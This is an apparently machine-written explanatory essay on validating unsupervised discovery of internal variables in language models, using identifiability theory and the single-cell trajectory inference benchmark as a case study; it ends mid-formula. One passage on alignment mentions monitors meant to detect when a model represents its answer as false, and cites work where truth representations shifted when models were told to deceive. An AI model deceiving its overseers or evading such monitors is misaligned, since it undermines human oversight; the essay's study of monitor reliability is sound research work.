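# How to Validate Unsupervised Discovery of Internal Variables in Language Models

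## What it means to find a variable without labels

Unsupervised discovery of internal variables is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks between input and output. It looks for quantities that a language model represents while it processes text, such as the truth of a statement or the length of the current line, without using examples marked with the right answer. This is useful for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because a model's output may be false or incomplete, and researchers could check it against a reliable reading of what the model represents. But without right answers to compare against, researchers also have no direct sign when the search has gone wrong.

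A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, a list of often thousands of numbers called the token's *activation* at that layer. An *internal variable* is any quantity the model represents in its activations. The standard tool for reading one is a *probe*, a small classifier or regression. To build a probe for truth, researchers collect statements whose truth they already know, record an activation h for each, and fit a weight vector w so that the weighted sum w · h is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, truth can be read from that layer's activations.

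Probes need labels, which are scarcest where the answers matter most. People cannot mark a model's conclusions right or wrong on questions they cannot answer themselves, or label a variable that no one has thought of. *Label-free methods* try to find a model's internal variables without labels.

### Searches in models and in cells

Latent-knowledge search looks for what a model represents as true, which may differ from what it outputs. Its best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the logical relation between a statement and its negation instead of labels. It searches for a probe whose outputs for the two are consistent and confident. The hope is that few variables other than truth behave this way.

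Sparse dictionary methods look for many variables at once. They rest on the idea of *superposition*: a model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates each activation h as Dz, where the columns of D are a large learned dictionary of directions and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error between h and Dz plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Each unit of the dictionary, with its direction and its pattern of activation, is an *SAE latent*, and researchers usually name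 a latent after examining the text that activates it.

Some variables may not fit on a single direction. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, so a loop would represent them better than a line. Manifold recovery is the search for such shapes. A *manifold* here is a curve or surface in activation space along which a variable changes continuously. The shape alone does not establish what produced it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features.

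Biologists face a similar problem when they study developing cells. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in an individual cell, but it destroys the cell. Each cell therefore yields only one measurement, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis*, and nobody can follow a single cell as it matures. The result is a table of cells by genes, much like an interpretability researcher's table of tokens by activation dimensions. *Trajectory inference* orders the cells along a hidden path, which may branch or loop, and a cell's inferred position on the path is its *pseudotime*. Similarity between cells is symmetric, so an ordering based on similarity alone does not show which end of the path is the beginning. Biologists have benchmarked 45 of the dozens of methods for this task, and interpretability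 researchers can learn from how they did it.

### Why a good fit can be the wrong answer

A label-free search needs a model that is *identifiable*, which *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines as one where two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of data. The paper's counterexample is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 10 with a deviation of 20, and no number of tosses can distinguish them. In practice, researchers accept a looser standard, in which the data and assumptions allow only one answer apart from harmless relabelling, such as reordering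 or rescaling the variables.

The classic failure takes two variables and a rotation. Suppose that an activation has just two dimensions and carries two internal variables: s₁, how strongly the model represents a statement as true, and s₂, how positive the statement's tone is. Let them be independent standard Gaussian variables, so that their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

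Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and define

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

u and v each have mean zero and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of s₂ and s₁, which is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v have the same joint distribution as s₁ and s₂. The density depends only on s₁² + s₂², which equals u² + v², so a scatter plot of the data is a round cloud with no preferred axes, however many points it contains.

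A method that returns u as truth is wrong, because u is an equal blend of truth and tone. Yet u and v together reconstruct the data perfectly (s₁ = (u − v)/√2) and pass any test of independence. The sign of u matches the sign of s₁ three times in four, because the two axes lie 45 degrees apart out of a possible 180. Someone with labels would notice the mismatches, but without labels the fit would look perfect, and a few spot checks might even look encouraging.

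When reconstruction is the only criterion, the problem does not depend on Gaussians. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for any autoencoder, inserting any invertible transformation after the encoder and undoing it before the decoder leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. An SAE's sparsity penalty favours some of these solutions over others, but several different sparse dictionaries can still reach similar scores, so a low loss does not prove that training found the right one.

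In the linear case, independent variables can be recovered if they are not Gaussian. If the two Gaussians are replaced with variables spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud becomes a square. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates depend on each other because v must be near zero when u is near its extreme. Only the original axes give independent variables. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this principle to recover linearly mixed sources up to their order, sign and scale, provided that the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

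### The impossibility results, and what lifts them

Linearity is a strong assumption to make about a neural network, and without it the argument from the square fails. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the reason to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For any two measured quantities x₁ and x₂, define z at each data point as the fraction of points with the same x₁ that have a smaller x₂. Whatever the value of x₁, z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so z is independent of x₁. Since x₁ and z together determine x₂, the pair (x₁, z) qualifies as a set of independent components. The construction could also start from any smooth mixture of x₁ and x₂, and each gives a different pair. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. They showed that if the data points are independent samples with no order in time or similar structure, the solution to nonlinear ICA is very far from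 unique, whatever distributions the true sources have.

Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem in work on disentanglement, the attempt to learn representations in which each coordinate tracks one factor of variation, such as the colour or position of an object in an image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any set of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new coordinate depends on every original factor while the distribution stays the same. The original and scrambled factors can therefore account for the same observations equally well, so a method that receives only those observations cannot determine which factors are the original ones.

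In the experiments that accompanied the theorem, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew, using six methods, six regularisation strengths and fifty random seeds. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest was due to the seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels, since reconstruction error and similar scores had no clear relation to disentanglement. Good settings also transferred poorly between data sets. Settings chosen on one data set and applied to another under the same metric matched or beat a random choice in 59 percent of trials. Small models of simple images are very different from language-model activations, but a researcher with ten SAEs and no ground truth has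 the same selection problem.

Locatello and colleagues do not conclude that the task is hopeless. Their theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that a method can exploit. A good deal of theory since has worked out which structure is enough:

- **Order in time.** If each source has its own regularities over time, the sources must be independent at every time lag as well as at each moment, and the extra constraints can rule out the scrambled solutions.
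- **A second observed variable.** Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved identifiability for sources whose distribution shifts with something the researcher can observe, of which a time index is one case. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, obtain a similar guarantee from sufficiently diverse classes of examples.
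- **Restrictions on the mixing.** *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) needs no second variable, only assumptions about how the sources combine, such as sparsity.
- **Sparse activity.** *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a result of this kind for the setting of SAEs, including the case of more features than dimensions, on conditions that include a cap on how many features any data point contains.

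Each guarantee depends on an assumption, and a method can fit the data well even when that assumption is false. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that an SAE still returns a reconstruction when the features break the conditions for recovery. Classical guarantees for dictionaries also require directions that are close to perpendicular, and Barez and colleagues think that substantial overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. Joshi and colleagues give an example involving methods that learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method cannot separate them and will recover a blend.

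### Three claims that sound alike

"We found the model's truth variable" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that truth can be read from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the method found truth rather than tone, popularity, or a blend of variables. The third is that the model uses the variable to compute its output. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

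A probe can sometimes read a variable from a network that has not learned it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe trained on BERT, an early language model, with its weights set at random. The probe still predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences with nontrivial accuracy. Even a random network's activations carry information about the input words. Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether a model uses a variable. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that a probe can accurately read the count from final-layer activations, although replacing those activations no longer affects the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing activations flips the prediction even where probes recover little about the count.

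Researchers often conflate these claims in published work. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half used wording that could suggest more than the method had established. They attributed this largely to unsettled terminology, and classifying the claims required some judgement about what verbs such as "encodes" imply.

An alignment argument nearly always needs the second claim. For example, a monitor might be meant to fire when a model represents its own answer as false. If the monitor uses a direction that tracks what most people believe, it will work on common knowledge but fail on questions where the model has more accurate information than its overseers. The identification also has to hold when circumstances change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which truth-related representations changed when researchers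 instructed models to deceive, which is the condition such a monitor is meant for.

Whether the third claim is necessary depends on the argument. Reading the right variable may be enough to extract an answer that a model represents but does not give. An argument about what the model will do, or about what happens if engineers suppress the variable, requires evidence that the model uses the variable. How precise the second claim must be also depends on the argument. Joshi and colleagues observe that a yes-or-no classifier still works after any invertible linear remixing of the variables, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating each variable. In the rotation example, a probe trained with labels would do as well on u and v as on s₁ and s₂, so the error arises when someone names one axis without labels.

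### Kinds of evidence

The most direct test of identification is to compare the method's output with *ground truth*, the correct value of the variable, known independently of the method. Researchers can get ground truth by choosing the variables themselves and simulating data from them. Running the method on this data shows clearly whether it recovers the variables, but how far that result applies to real data depends on how well the simulator reproduces what makes real data difficult.

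Validating a method on real data requires an independent measurement of the variable. A reference answer is a *gold standard* if it comes from a source other than the method's input data, such as a laboratory's record of the day it collected each cell. It is a *silver standard* if someone derived it from those same data, perhaps by clustering the cells and joining the clusters into a path by eye. Agreement with a silver standard may mean only that the two analyses share an assumption. When no reference exists, researchers use a *proxy metric*, a score such as reconstruction error that stands in for agreement with ground truth. The disentanglement experiments show that proxy metrics can be badly misleading.

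*Stability* means that results agree when the data change slightly or the random seed changes. Instability is a bad sign, and SAEs are often unstable. Barez and colleagues report that commonly fewer than half of the latents recur when only the seed changes. Stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method with a built-in preference for u would return u every time.

Two controls test the scoring itself. A *null control* is a run on data or components in which the structure being sought is absent or random, and it shows what score arises without that structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from the most famous example, a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" responses because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. For a neural network, the natural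 null control is the same architecture with random weights. Using a partly trained copy or a random rotation of the activations is a narrower test. An *oracle* is a control that is given the right answer by construction, so a sound metric must rank it at the top, and a metric that scores ordinary methods higher is measuring something else.

Testing a claim that a model uses a variable requires an *intervention*: researchers change an activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. Interpretability has an advantage over cell biology here, because sequencing destroys the cell, while anyone with access to a model's internals can rerun it on the same input with a single activation altered. Barez and colleagues list three checks for an SAE latent: removing it should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the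 matching behaviour, and the effect should not extend to other concepts.

Failure on the first check is hard to interpret because other parts of a network can compensate for the missing piece. Success is also ambiguous. A direction that steers a model towards refusal can be used to control refusal, but it may mix several concepts, and the model may not rely on it in normal operation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that even in networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation, a single algorithm could match the network's causal behaviour through several different subspaces of its activations.

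## The benchmark of 45 methods for ordering cells

According to the Springer Nature Communities post *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods*, research on trajectory inference took off in 2014, when two laboratories published the methods Monocle and Wanderlust, and within about five years there were more than 70 methods, which often gave contradictory results on the same cells. In the accompanying paper of the same name, Saelens, Cannoodt and colleagues (2019) tested 45 methods. The test set contained 110 real and 229 synthetic datasets, according to BioTuring, a company that makes software for single-cell analysis.

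The benchmark scored four things that users had told the team they worried about: accuracy, stability, running time on large datasets, and software quality. Accuracy was the hardest to score because the methods return very different kinds of output, the correct trajectory for real cells is rarely known, and a trajectory can be right in some respects and wrong in others.

### A common format for unlike outputs

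Some trajectory methods return a single number for each cell. Others return clusters and the links between them, or the probability that a cell will end up as each mature type. Saelens and colleagues converted all these outputs into networks of *milestones*, which mark the start, the ends and the branching points of a trajectory, and sometimes points in between. Each link has a length, and each cell has percentages that give its position. A cell that is 70 percent of the way from milestone X to milestone A scores 30 percent for X and 70 percent for A.

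Once every output has this form, anyone can measure the *geodesic distance* between two cells, which is the length of the path between them along the network. Suppose X is a branching point with a link of length 1 to A and a link of length 3 to B. One cell is 90 percent of the way from X to A, and another is 20 percent of the way from X to B. The path between them runs through X, so its length is 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.5. The format can also place a cell among three or more milestones, because some cells have not yet committed to a branch.

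The team converted the methods' outputs in seven ways. For example, it turned an ordinary pseudotime into a line between two milestones, and a cyclic pseudotime into a ring of three milestones. If a method returned a pseudotime and end-state probabilities, the team multiplied each probability by the pseudotime. A cell at pseudotime 0.6 with a 75 percent chance of becoming type A and a 25 percent chance of becoming type B would get 45 percent A, 15 percent B and 40 percent start.

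Some conversions required judgement. To limit the number of milestones in Sincell's output, the team merged clusters until the share of endpoints fell below a cutoff, by default a quarter. A poor score could come from a choice like this rather than from the method itself. The team asked each method's developers to comment on its conversion, and about a third replied. A benchmark of interpretability methods would have the same problem, since CCS returns one probe, an SAE returns thousands of latents, and a manifold method returns a curve or surface.

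Many of the 45 methods are not strictly label-free, because they need prior information such as a cell known to be at the start, the number of branches, or even the grouping of cells into states. Saelens and colleagues took this information from the reference trajectory, so some methods received part of the answer. This seems to have made little difference, since in the preprint, which covered 29 methods, those that received prior information ranked in the middle on average.

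### Reference answers for real cells

For real data, the team searched the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public archive, for studies that had sampled cells at different stages of a process. Each reference trajectory consists of groups of cells and the connections between them, both taken from the original study. A dataset counted as a gold standard if the groups came from a source such as the time of sampling, the origin of the sample, or a physical sorting of the cells. The rest were silver standards, usually because their groups came from clustering the cells by gene expression.

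Even the gold standards have weaknesses. The gold-standard label depends on how researchers grouped the cells, not on how they connected the groups. For the connections, Saelens and colleagues used whichever network the original researchers had validated or considered most likely. The references also place every cell in a group at the same milestone, so they can show that one group comes before another but not the order of cells within a group.

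Gold standards are also scarce. Smolander, Junttila and Elo (2023), in *Cell-connectivity-guided trajectory inference from single-cell data*, reran the benchmark on its 216 tree-shaped trajectories, a category that includes simple lines. Only 26 of them were real data with a gold standard, another 54 had a silver standard, and 136 were synthetic.

### Four simulators

Saelens and colleagues made their synthetic data with four simulators. Splatter creates nonlinear paths between states that have different patterns of gene activity. PROSSTT mixes several expression programs, whose strengths follow random walks along the trajectory. It crashed so often that only 19 of 50 planned datasets were usable. The team wrote the other two simulators, dyntoy and dyngen. dyntoy builds a random network, lays it out in two dimensions and makes each gene most active around some point in the layout. dyngen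 simulates genes that regulate one another, and the trajectory emerges from their interactions.

To make the synthetic data realistic, the team first measured how many genes change along each trajectory in the real datasets, how many molecules the sequencer counted per cell, and how often it missed a gene's activity altogether, an error known as dropout. They clustered the real datasets by these properties, picked ten representative ones, and passed their values to the simulators. Each synthetic dataset therefore has about as many cells and genes as a real one, with similar noise.

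A dyngen simulation starts from a *module network*, a diagram of how groups of genes switch one another on or off. The diagram largely determines the shape of the trajectory. *Spearheading future omics analyses using dyngen, a multi-modal simulator of single cells* (Cannoodt, Saelens and colleagues, 2021) gives the basic designs. A chain in which each module activates the next produces a line. If the last module represses the first, the line becomes a cycle. Two modules that repress each other produce a fork, because whichever becomes more active shuts the other down.

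The program then adds individual genes. For the benchmark, it assigned 5 percent of the trajectory's genes to the modules as the main regulators. It attached further genes as targets, following connection patterns from real gene networks.

Next comes the simulation of the cells. Each gene has an amount x of messenger RNA, which is what sequencing measures, and an amount y of the protein made from it, which may regulate other genes. Apart from noise, the two change over time as

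dx/dt = m·f − λx and dy/dt = r·x − Λy.

Here m and r are production rates, λ and Λ are degradation rates, and f is a number between 0 and 1 for how active the gene is, given the proteins that regulate it. Take a gene with one repressor that can shut it off completely. If p is the amount of the repressor, then

f = 1/(1 + (p/k)ⁿ),

where k is the amount that leaves the gene half active and n sets how sharply the gene responds. With n = 2, tripling the repressor from k to 3k cuts f from 1/2 to 1/10. When two genes repress each other in this way, a small lead for one of them can grow into a large one. The simulator adds random noise at every time step, so repeated runs can end on different branches, and the team ran each network 32 times. The later version that Cannoodt and colleagues describe drops these equations and simulates chemical reactions one at a time, which works better when a cell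 contains only a few molecules of each kind.

To simulate the experiment, the program also samples cells from across the 32 runs and adds housekeeping genes, which are unrelated to the trajectory. It then draws a random count for each gene and sets some counts to zero to mimic dropout.

The last step is to work out each simulated cell's true position. Each run moves along the trajectory at its own pace, so a cell's age in the simulation is not a reliable measure of its progress. The team wrote down the order in which the modules should switch on and off along each path, then used dynamic time warping to stretch and compress each run's time axis until it matched one of these patterns as closely as possible. So even in a simulation, the ground truth comes from a fitting procedure. But that procedure uses the modules' activity before simulated sequencing noise is added, which the benchmarked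 methods never see.

Researchers still test new methods on dyngen data. *FIERCE* (2026), which introduces a method of the same name, used dyngen to simulate ten forks of 5,000 cells each and ran the new method alongside Slingshot, Monocle 3 and scVelo. FIERCE needs a network of protein interactions as input, and for this test its developers supplied the simulator's own gene network. Nobody who studies real cells has the true network, so the test may overstate how well the method would work on real cells.

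### Four scores for one trajectory

Saelens and colleagues compared each predicted trajectory with its reference in four ways. The first metric, the Hamming-Ipsen-Mikhailov score, compares the shapes of the two networks by combining the difference in the lengths of their links with the difference in how many links meet at each milestone. Smolander and colleagues point out that the score doesn't depend on where the cells are, so any two lines get a perfect score of 1, even if the cells on them have nothing else in common.

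A second metric, the branch F1 score, measures whether the right cells share a branch. The third, the position score, uses geodesic distances, because a cell in the right place should also be the right distance from all the other cells. The team sampled 100 cells from each trajectory as waypoints, measured the distance from every waypoint to every other cell, and calculated the rank correlation between the distances in the prediction and in the reference. The fourth metric covers genes, since biologists often infer a trajectory to find the genes that change along it. For this metric, the team trained random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict gene activity from the cells' positions, then measured whether the same genes were important in the prediction and the reference.

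A small example shows why one score is not enough. Six cells lie on a fork, with a and b on the trunk, c and d on one branch, and e and f on the other. A method puts all six on a single line, with a first, then b, then c and e together, then d and f together. Every cell is at the correct depth, so the pseudotime correlates perfectly with the truth even though the method has missed the fork.

The branch F1 score detects the mistake. It measures the overlap between two branches as the number of cells in both divided by the number of cells in either. The line has only one branch, {a,b,c,d,e,f}, which shares two of its six cells with each true branch, so every overlap is 2/6 = 1/3. *Recovery* is the best overlap for each true branch, averaged over the true branches, and here it is 1/3. *Relevance* is the same average taken over the predicted branches, and with only one of those it is also 1/3.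 The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is 1/3 as well. Other wrong answers give the following scores:

| Branches that the method returns | Recovery | Relevance | Branch F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b}, {c,d}, {e,f} (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {a,b,c,d}, {e,f} | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Six branches of one cell each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| {a,b,c,d,e,f} (the line) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
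| {a,c}, {b,e}, {d,f} | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The answer in the bottom row is a fork with three branches, so its topology score could be perfect. Yet it separates every pair of cells that belong together, and its F1 score is no better than the line's. The example also shows that a score's scale can be misleading, which a null control would reveal. A score of 0.33 here doesn't mean that the method got a third of the way to the right answer, because neither answer contains useful information about which cells share a branch.

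The position score also penalises the line. Suppose the trunk splits at b and neighbouring cells are one unit apart. In the true fork, d and f are four units apart, further than any other pair, but the line puts them in the same place. Over the fifteen pairs of cells, the rank correlation between true and predicted distances is only about 0.18. The penalty would be much smaller on a fork with a long trunk and short branches. In the preprint, however, methods that can only return lines had the best position scores, even on data with more complex trajectories.

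### Testing the metrics before the methods

To test the metrics, the team drew up rules that a good metric should obey, then deliberately altered trajectories and compared the scores before and after. For example, shuffling the cells along a branch should lower a position score, and adding a false branch should lower a topology score. This kind of check needs no trajectory method, and it is just as useful for the proxy metrics that researchers apply to SAEs.

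The researchers took a long time to choose the metrics. In their post for Springer Nature Communities, they recall replacing three of the four between the preprint and the final revision. Of the final four, only the correlation of distances appears in the March 2018 preprint. The preprint compared topologies by *edge flips*, the smallest number of links to add or remove to turn one network into the other. This number is impractical to compute exactly for large networks.

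The preprint also used a random forest to predict each cell's true position from its predicted position. This was meant to credit methods that keep similar cells together even when they get the overall order wrong. The score works much like a probe trained with labels, so the blended variables u and v from the rotation example would pass, which would make it a poor test of identification.

The leading methods changed along with the metrics. In the preprint, Slingshot, TSCAN and Monocle DDRTree clearly outperformed the others, while the final paper highlights PAGA, Slingshot and SCORPIUS as performing well overall. The new metrics may not be the only reason, because the final paper also covered more methods and included stability and running time in its overall results. Several of the people who ran the benchmark also developed SCORPIUS, so reruns by other groups would be welcome.

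To get one accuracy score per method, the team first rescaled the results on each dataset by the average and spread of all the methods' scores, so that easy and hard datasets would count equally. They then averaged over datasets in a way that kept the many linear ones from dominating, and took the geometric mean of the four metrics. One low score reduces a geometric mean more than it reduces an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52. Any run that crashed, took more than an hour or needed more than 16 gigabytes of memory scored zero.

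Because of the rescaling, the overall score shows how a method did compared with the others. If every method fails on a dataset, the least bad one still scores well.

### Simple baselines and a fair test of stability

The comparison also included three simple baselines that take only a few lines of code. All of them start with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The first uses a cell's coordinate on the first component as its pseudotime, as a few published studies had done. The second plots the cells on two components and uses each cell's angle around the origin, which places the cells on a cycle. The third groups the cells into clusters, connects the clusters with a minimum spanning tree, and moves each cell to the nearest point on the tree. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the clusters.

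Many of the specialised methods follow the same procedure as the third baseline, so comparing them with it shows what their additions contribute. However, none of the three baselines is a null control, because they all ran on data that contain a trajectory. The preprint's plans for future work included tests on data without a clear trajectory.

Saelens and colleagues decided not to test stability by running each method twice on the same data. Many methods use random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. When the team read the methods' source code, they found that quite a few reset the seed to the same value on every run, so these methods return exactly the same trajectory each time they run on the same data. The post in Springer Nature Communities describes this as a way to "fake stability". A slightly different sample of cells might still lead to a very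 different trajectory.

The team therefore selected some of the datasets and drew ten random subsamples from each, keeping 95 percent of the cells and 95 percent of the genes each time. They ran every method on all ten subsamples and used the four accuracy metrics to compare each result with the next.

Methods that fix the shape of the trajectory in advance tended to be very stable, as the team had expected. A method that can only return a line, for example, returns the same topology every time. Among the methods that infer the shape from the data, Slingshot was more stable than PAGA, and PAGA was more stable than pCreode and Monocle DDRTree. Slingshot also tends to return simple shapes, which may explain part of its stability.

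### No method was best everywhere

Performance varied widely across datasets and depended heavily on the shape of the true trajectory. Slingshot usually did better on simple shapes, while PAGA, pCreode and RaceID/StemID did better on trees and more complex networks. Even the methods that can return almost any shape were not the best on every type. The methods' rankings also often differed by metric. Monocle and the tree version of PAGA had better topology scores, and Slingshot was better at ordering cells and assigning them to branches.

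Slingshot tended to produce trajectories with too few branches, whereas PAGA, pCreode and Monocle DDRTree tended to produce ones that were too complex. Some of these errors occurred on synthetic data where a simple plot made the correct shape easy to see. The preprint reports that, with default settings, Slingshot got the shape exactly right on half of the datasets with a single fork or merger, and Monocle DDRTree, by far the best method for trees, found the correct tree 12 percent of the time.

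Smolander and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reran the benchmark to test their own method, Totem. Slingshot was the best of three methods on linear trajectories, and Totem was the best on branching ones. They attribute Slingshot's weakness on branches to the step that chooses the number of clusters, which tends to choose too few. But when they gave Slingshot the true clusters for one simulated trajectory with several branches, it still connected them in a line.

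Since different methods succeed on different data, Saelens and colleagues calculated how much a user could gain by running several. They called a result a top model if its overall score was at least 95 percent of the best score on that dataset. The best single method produced a top model on about 27 percent of datasets. Running six more methods raised the chance of getting at least one top model to as much as 74 percent.

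A top model is only close to the best available model, which may still be wrong. The 74 percent is the chance that at least one of the seven trajectories is near-best, and a user would need the reference to know which one.

Smolander and colleagues clustered the cells in each dataset in 10,000 different ways, ranked the results by several criteria and also at random, and built trajectories from the top 100 in each ranking. The random ranking did best when they used the reference to pick the best trajectory from each set, because its candidates were the most varied. But it did worst when they averaged over all the trajectories in a set, so varied candidates help only if there is a way to identify the right one.

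Saelens and colleagues also checked whether the different kinds of data led to similar conclusions. Methods' scores on silver-standard data and on each simulator's output correlated at 0.5 to 0.9 with their scores on gold-standard data. The team took this to confirm that the gold standards were accurate and the simulations relevant, and gave more weight to the sources with higher correlations. A correlation of 0.9 is reassuring, but at 0.5 one set of scores accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. Some of the agreement may have little to do with biology, since a method that often crashes will score badly on every kind of data. In the preprint, the team warns that simulated data can favour methods whose assumptions match the simulator's.

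Many methods were too slow for practical use. Most of those that infer trees or more complex networks could not finish within an hour on 10,000 cells and 10,000 genes, about the size of a typical experiment at the time. Only a handful could process a million cells in a day. The team also graded each method's code and documentation against a checklist, and found no clear relation between software quality and accuracy.

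### Confirming a trajectory with several methods

"A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods" recommends choosing a method mainly by the expected shape of the trajectory, then confirming the trajectory and any conclusions drawn from it with several methods, to guard against results that depend on one algorithm or parameter setting. It also suggests trying a method that makes fewer assumptions about shape, even when the shape seems known. If a method that could return a tree returns a line, that is better evidence for a line than the output of a method that can only return lines. If it returns something more complex, the biology may be more complicated than the user thought.

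Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work in different ways, but almost half of the methods in the preprint used a minimum spanning tree. Two of these might agree on a path because the cells follow it, or because both methods build the same kind of tree from similar clusters. The benchmark measured how often at least one of several methods does well, but not how often a trajectory is correct when several methods agree on it.

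Smolander and colleagues describe the standard approach as trying several methods and keeping the trajectory that makes the most biological sense. This may well lead to better trajectories, because biologists know a lot about how cells develop. But a trajectory chosen because it fits an expectation is poor evidence for that expectation.

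## What simulated cells failed to test

About two thirds of the datasets in the 45-method benchmark were synthetic, so its results depend on how closely simulated cells resemble real ones. Lähnemann and colleagues (2020) observed in *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science* that many analysis packages come with their own simulators, and that it can be unclear how accurately these reflect real cells. A developer who writes both a method and the simulator that tests it can easily build the same assumptions into both. For example, a simulator might create cell types by raising the average activity of a few genes in each type, which produces compact, well-separated groups that even a simple clustering algorithm can find.

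### Realistic data and reliable rankings

*The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 simulators that generate cells meant to resemble a real dataset, used as a template. It drew 26 templates from 12 published datasets. Ten templates contained a single uniform group of cells, eight contained several batches (replicates of an experiment), and eight contained several cell types.

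They compared each simulated dataset with its template on properties such as how much each gene's expression varies and how many genes the sequencer detects in each cell. Their main measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60 percent of real cells and 35 percent of simulated cells have fewer than 2,000 detected genes, and the gap is no wider at any other threshold, the distance is 0.25.

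The simulators tended to do worst at reproducing relationships, such as the correlation between cells and the differences between groups. Clustering and trajectory methods rely on these relationships. ZINB-WaVE, scDesign2 and muscat came closest to the real data overall. Splatter, one of the four simulators in the trajectory benchmark, ranked in the middle on most properties, although it was by far the most popular simulator in the published benchmarks that the team surveyed. ZINB-WaVE had also done well in *A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Cao, Yang and Yang, 2021), an earlier comparison of 12 simulators on 35 real datasets.

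Crowell and colleagues tested whether methods rank in the same order on simulated cells as on real ones, which would make unrealistic details matter less. They ran nine clustering methods on the eight templates with several cell types, then on simulated copies of them. The methods scored consistently higher on the copies, and their ranking there correlated poorly with their ranking on the real cells. Rankings from different simulators also correlated poorly with one another. The correlations were poor partly because some simulated data were so easy that the methods performed almost equally well, and tiny differences decided their order.

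Simulation did better at ranking six methods for batch correction, which removes technical differences between replicates. The methods again looked better on simulated data than on real data, but for most simulators the two sets of scores correlated well. So success at ranking methods for one task is little evidence that simulation will rank them well for another.

A more realistic simulator did not reliably give a more accurate ranking either. The simulator muscat was among the most realistic, but its rankings of both kinds of method were rather inconsistent with those from real data. SPsimSeq was mediocre at imitating real cells but gave the most faithful ranking of batch-correction methods. A simulator can score well on average across many properties and still fail on the one that matters for a particular task, and Crowell and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which properties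 matter.

Making a simulator more realistic can also make the ground truth less clear. If a researcher sets a simulator to double the activity of 50 genes in one cell type, the right answer is a list of those 50 genes. A simulator that copies the differences between cell types from real data gives more natural results, but it may not supply a list of which genes differ, in which case someone has to choose a cutoff for how large a difference counts.

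Crowell and colleagues left out trajectory simulators, including dyngen and PROSSTT, because they generate some or all of their data from scratch, so there is no template to compare it with. These simulators also need many settings that are hard to justify. The best evidence for them is still the original benchmark's comparison with gold-standard data, and the clustering results are a reason to worry about the weaker correlations it found.

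### Paths in shuffled data

Every dataset in the benchmark contained a trajectory, so the benchmark did not penalize methods that always find one. Real samples may not contain one. *Investigating biological nitrogen fixation via single-cell transcriptomics* warns that a method that cannot represent separate trajectories may draw branches between unrelated cell types.

The benchmark's preprint had proposed a test on data without trajectories. Tenha and Song (2022), in *Inference of trajectory presence by tree dimension and subset specificity*, later created such data by shuffling a copy of each of the benchmark's datasets so that the genes no longer varied together. They used the copies to test a new trajectory detector but did not run the 45 methods on them.

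The detector joins all the cells with a minimum spanning tree and measures how much the tree branches. For a tree with N cells, L tips and a longest path of D links, the measure is

T = (N + ⌈L/2 − 1⌉)/(D + 1),

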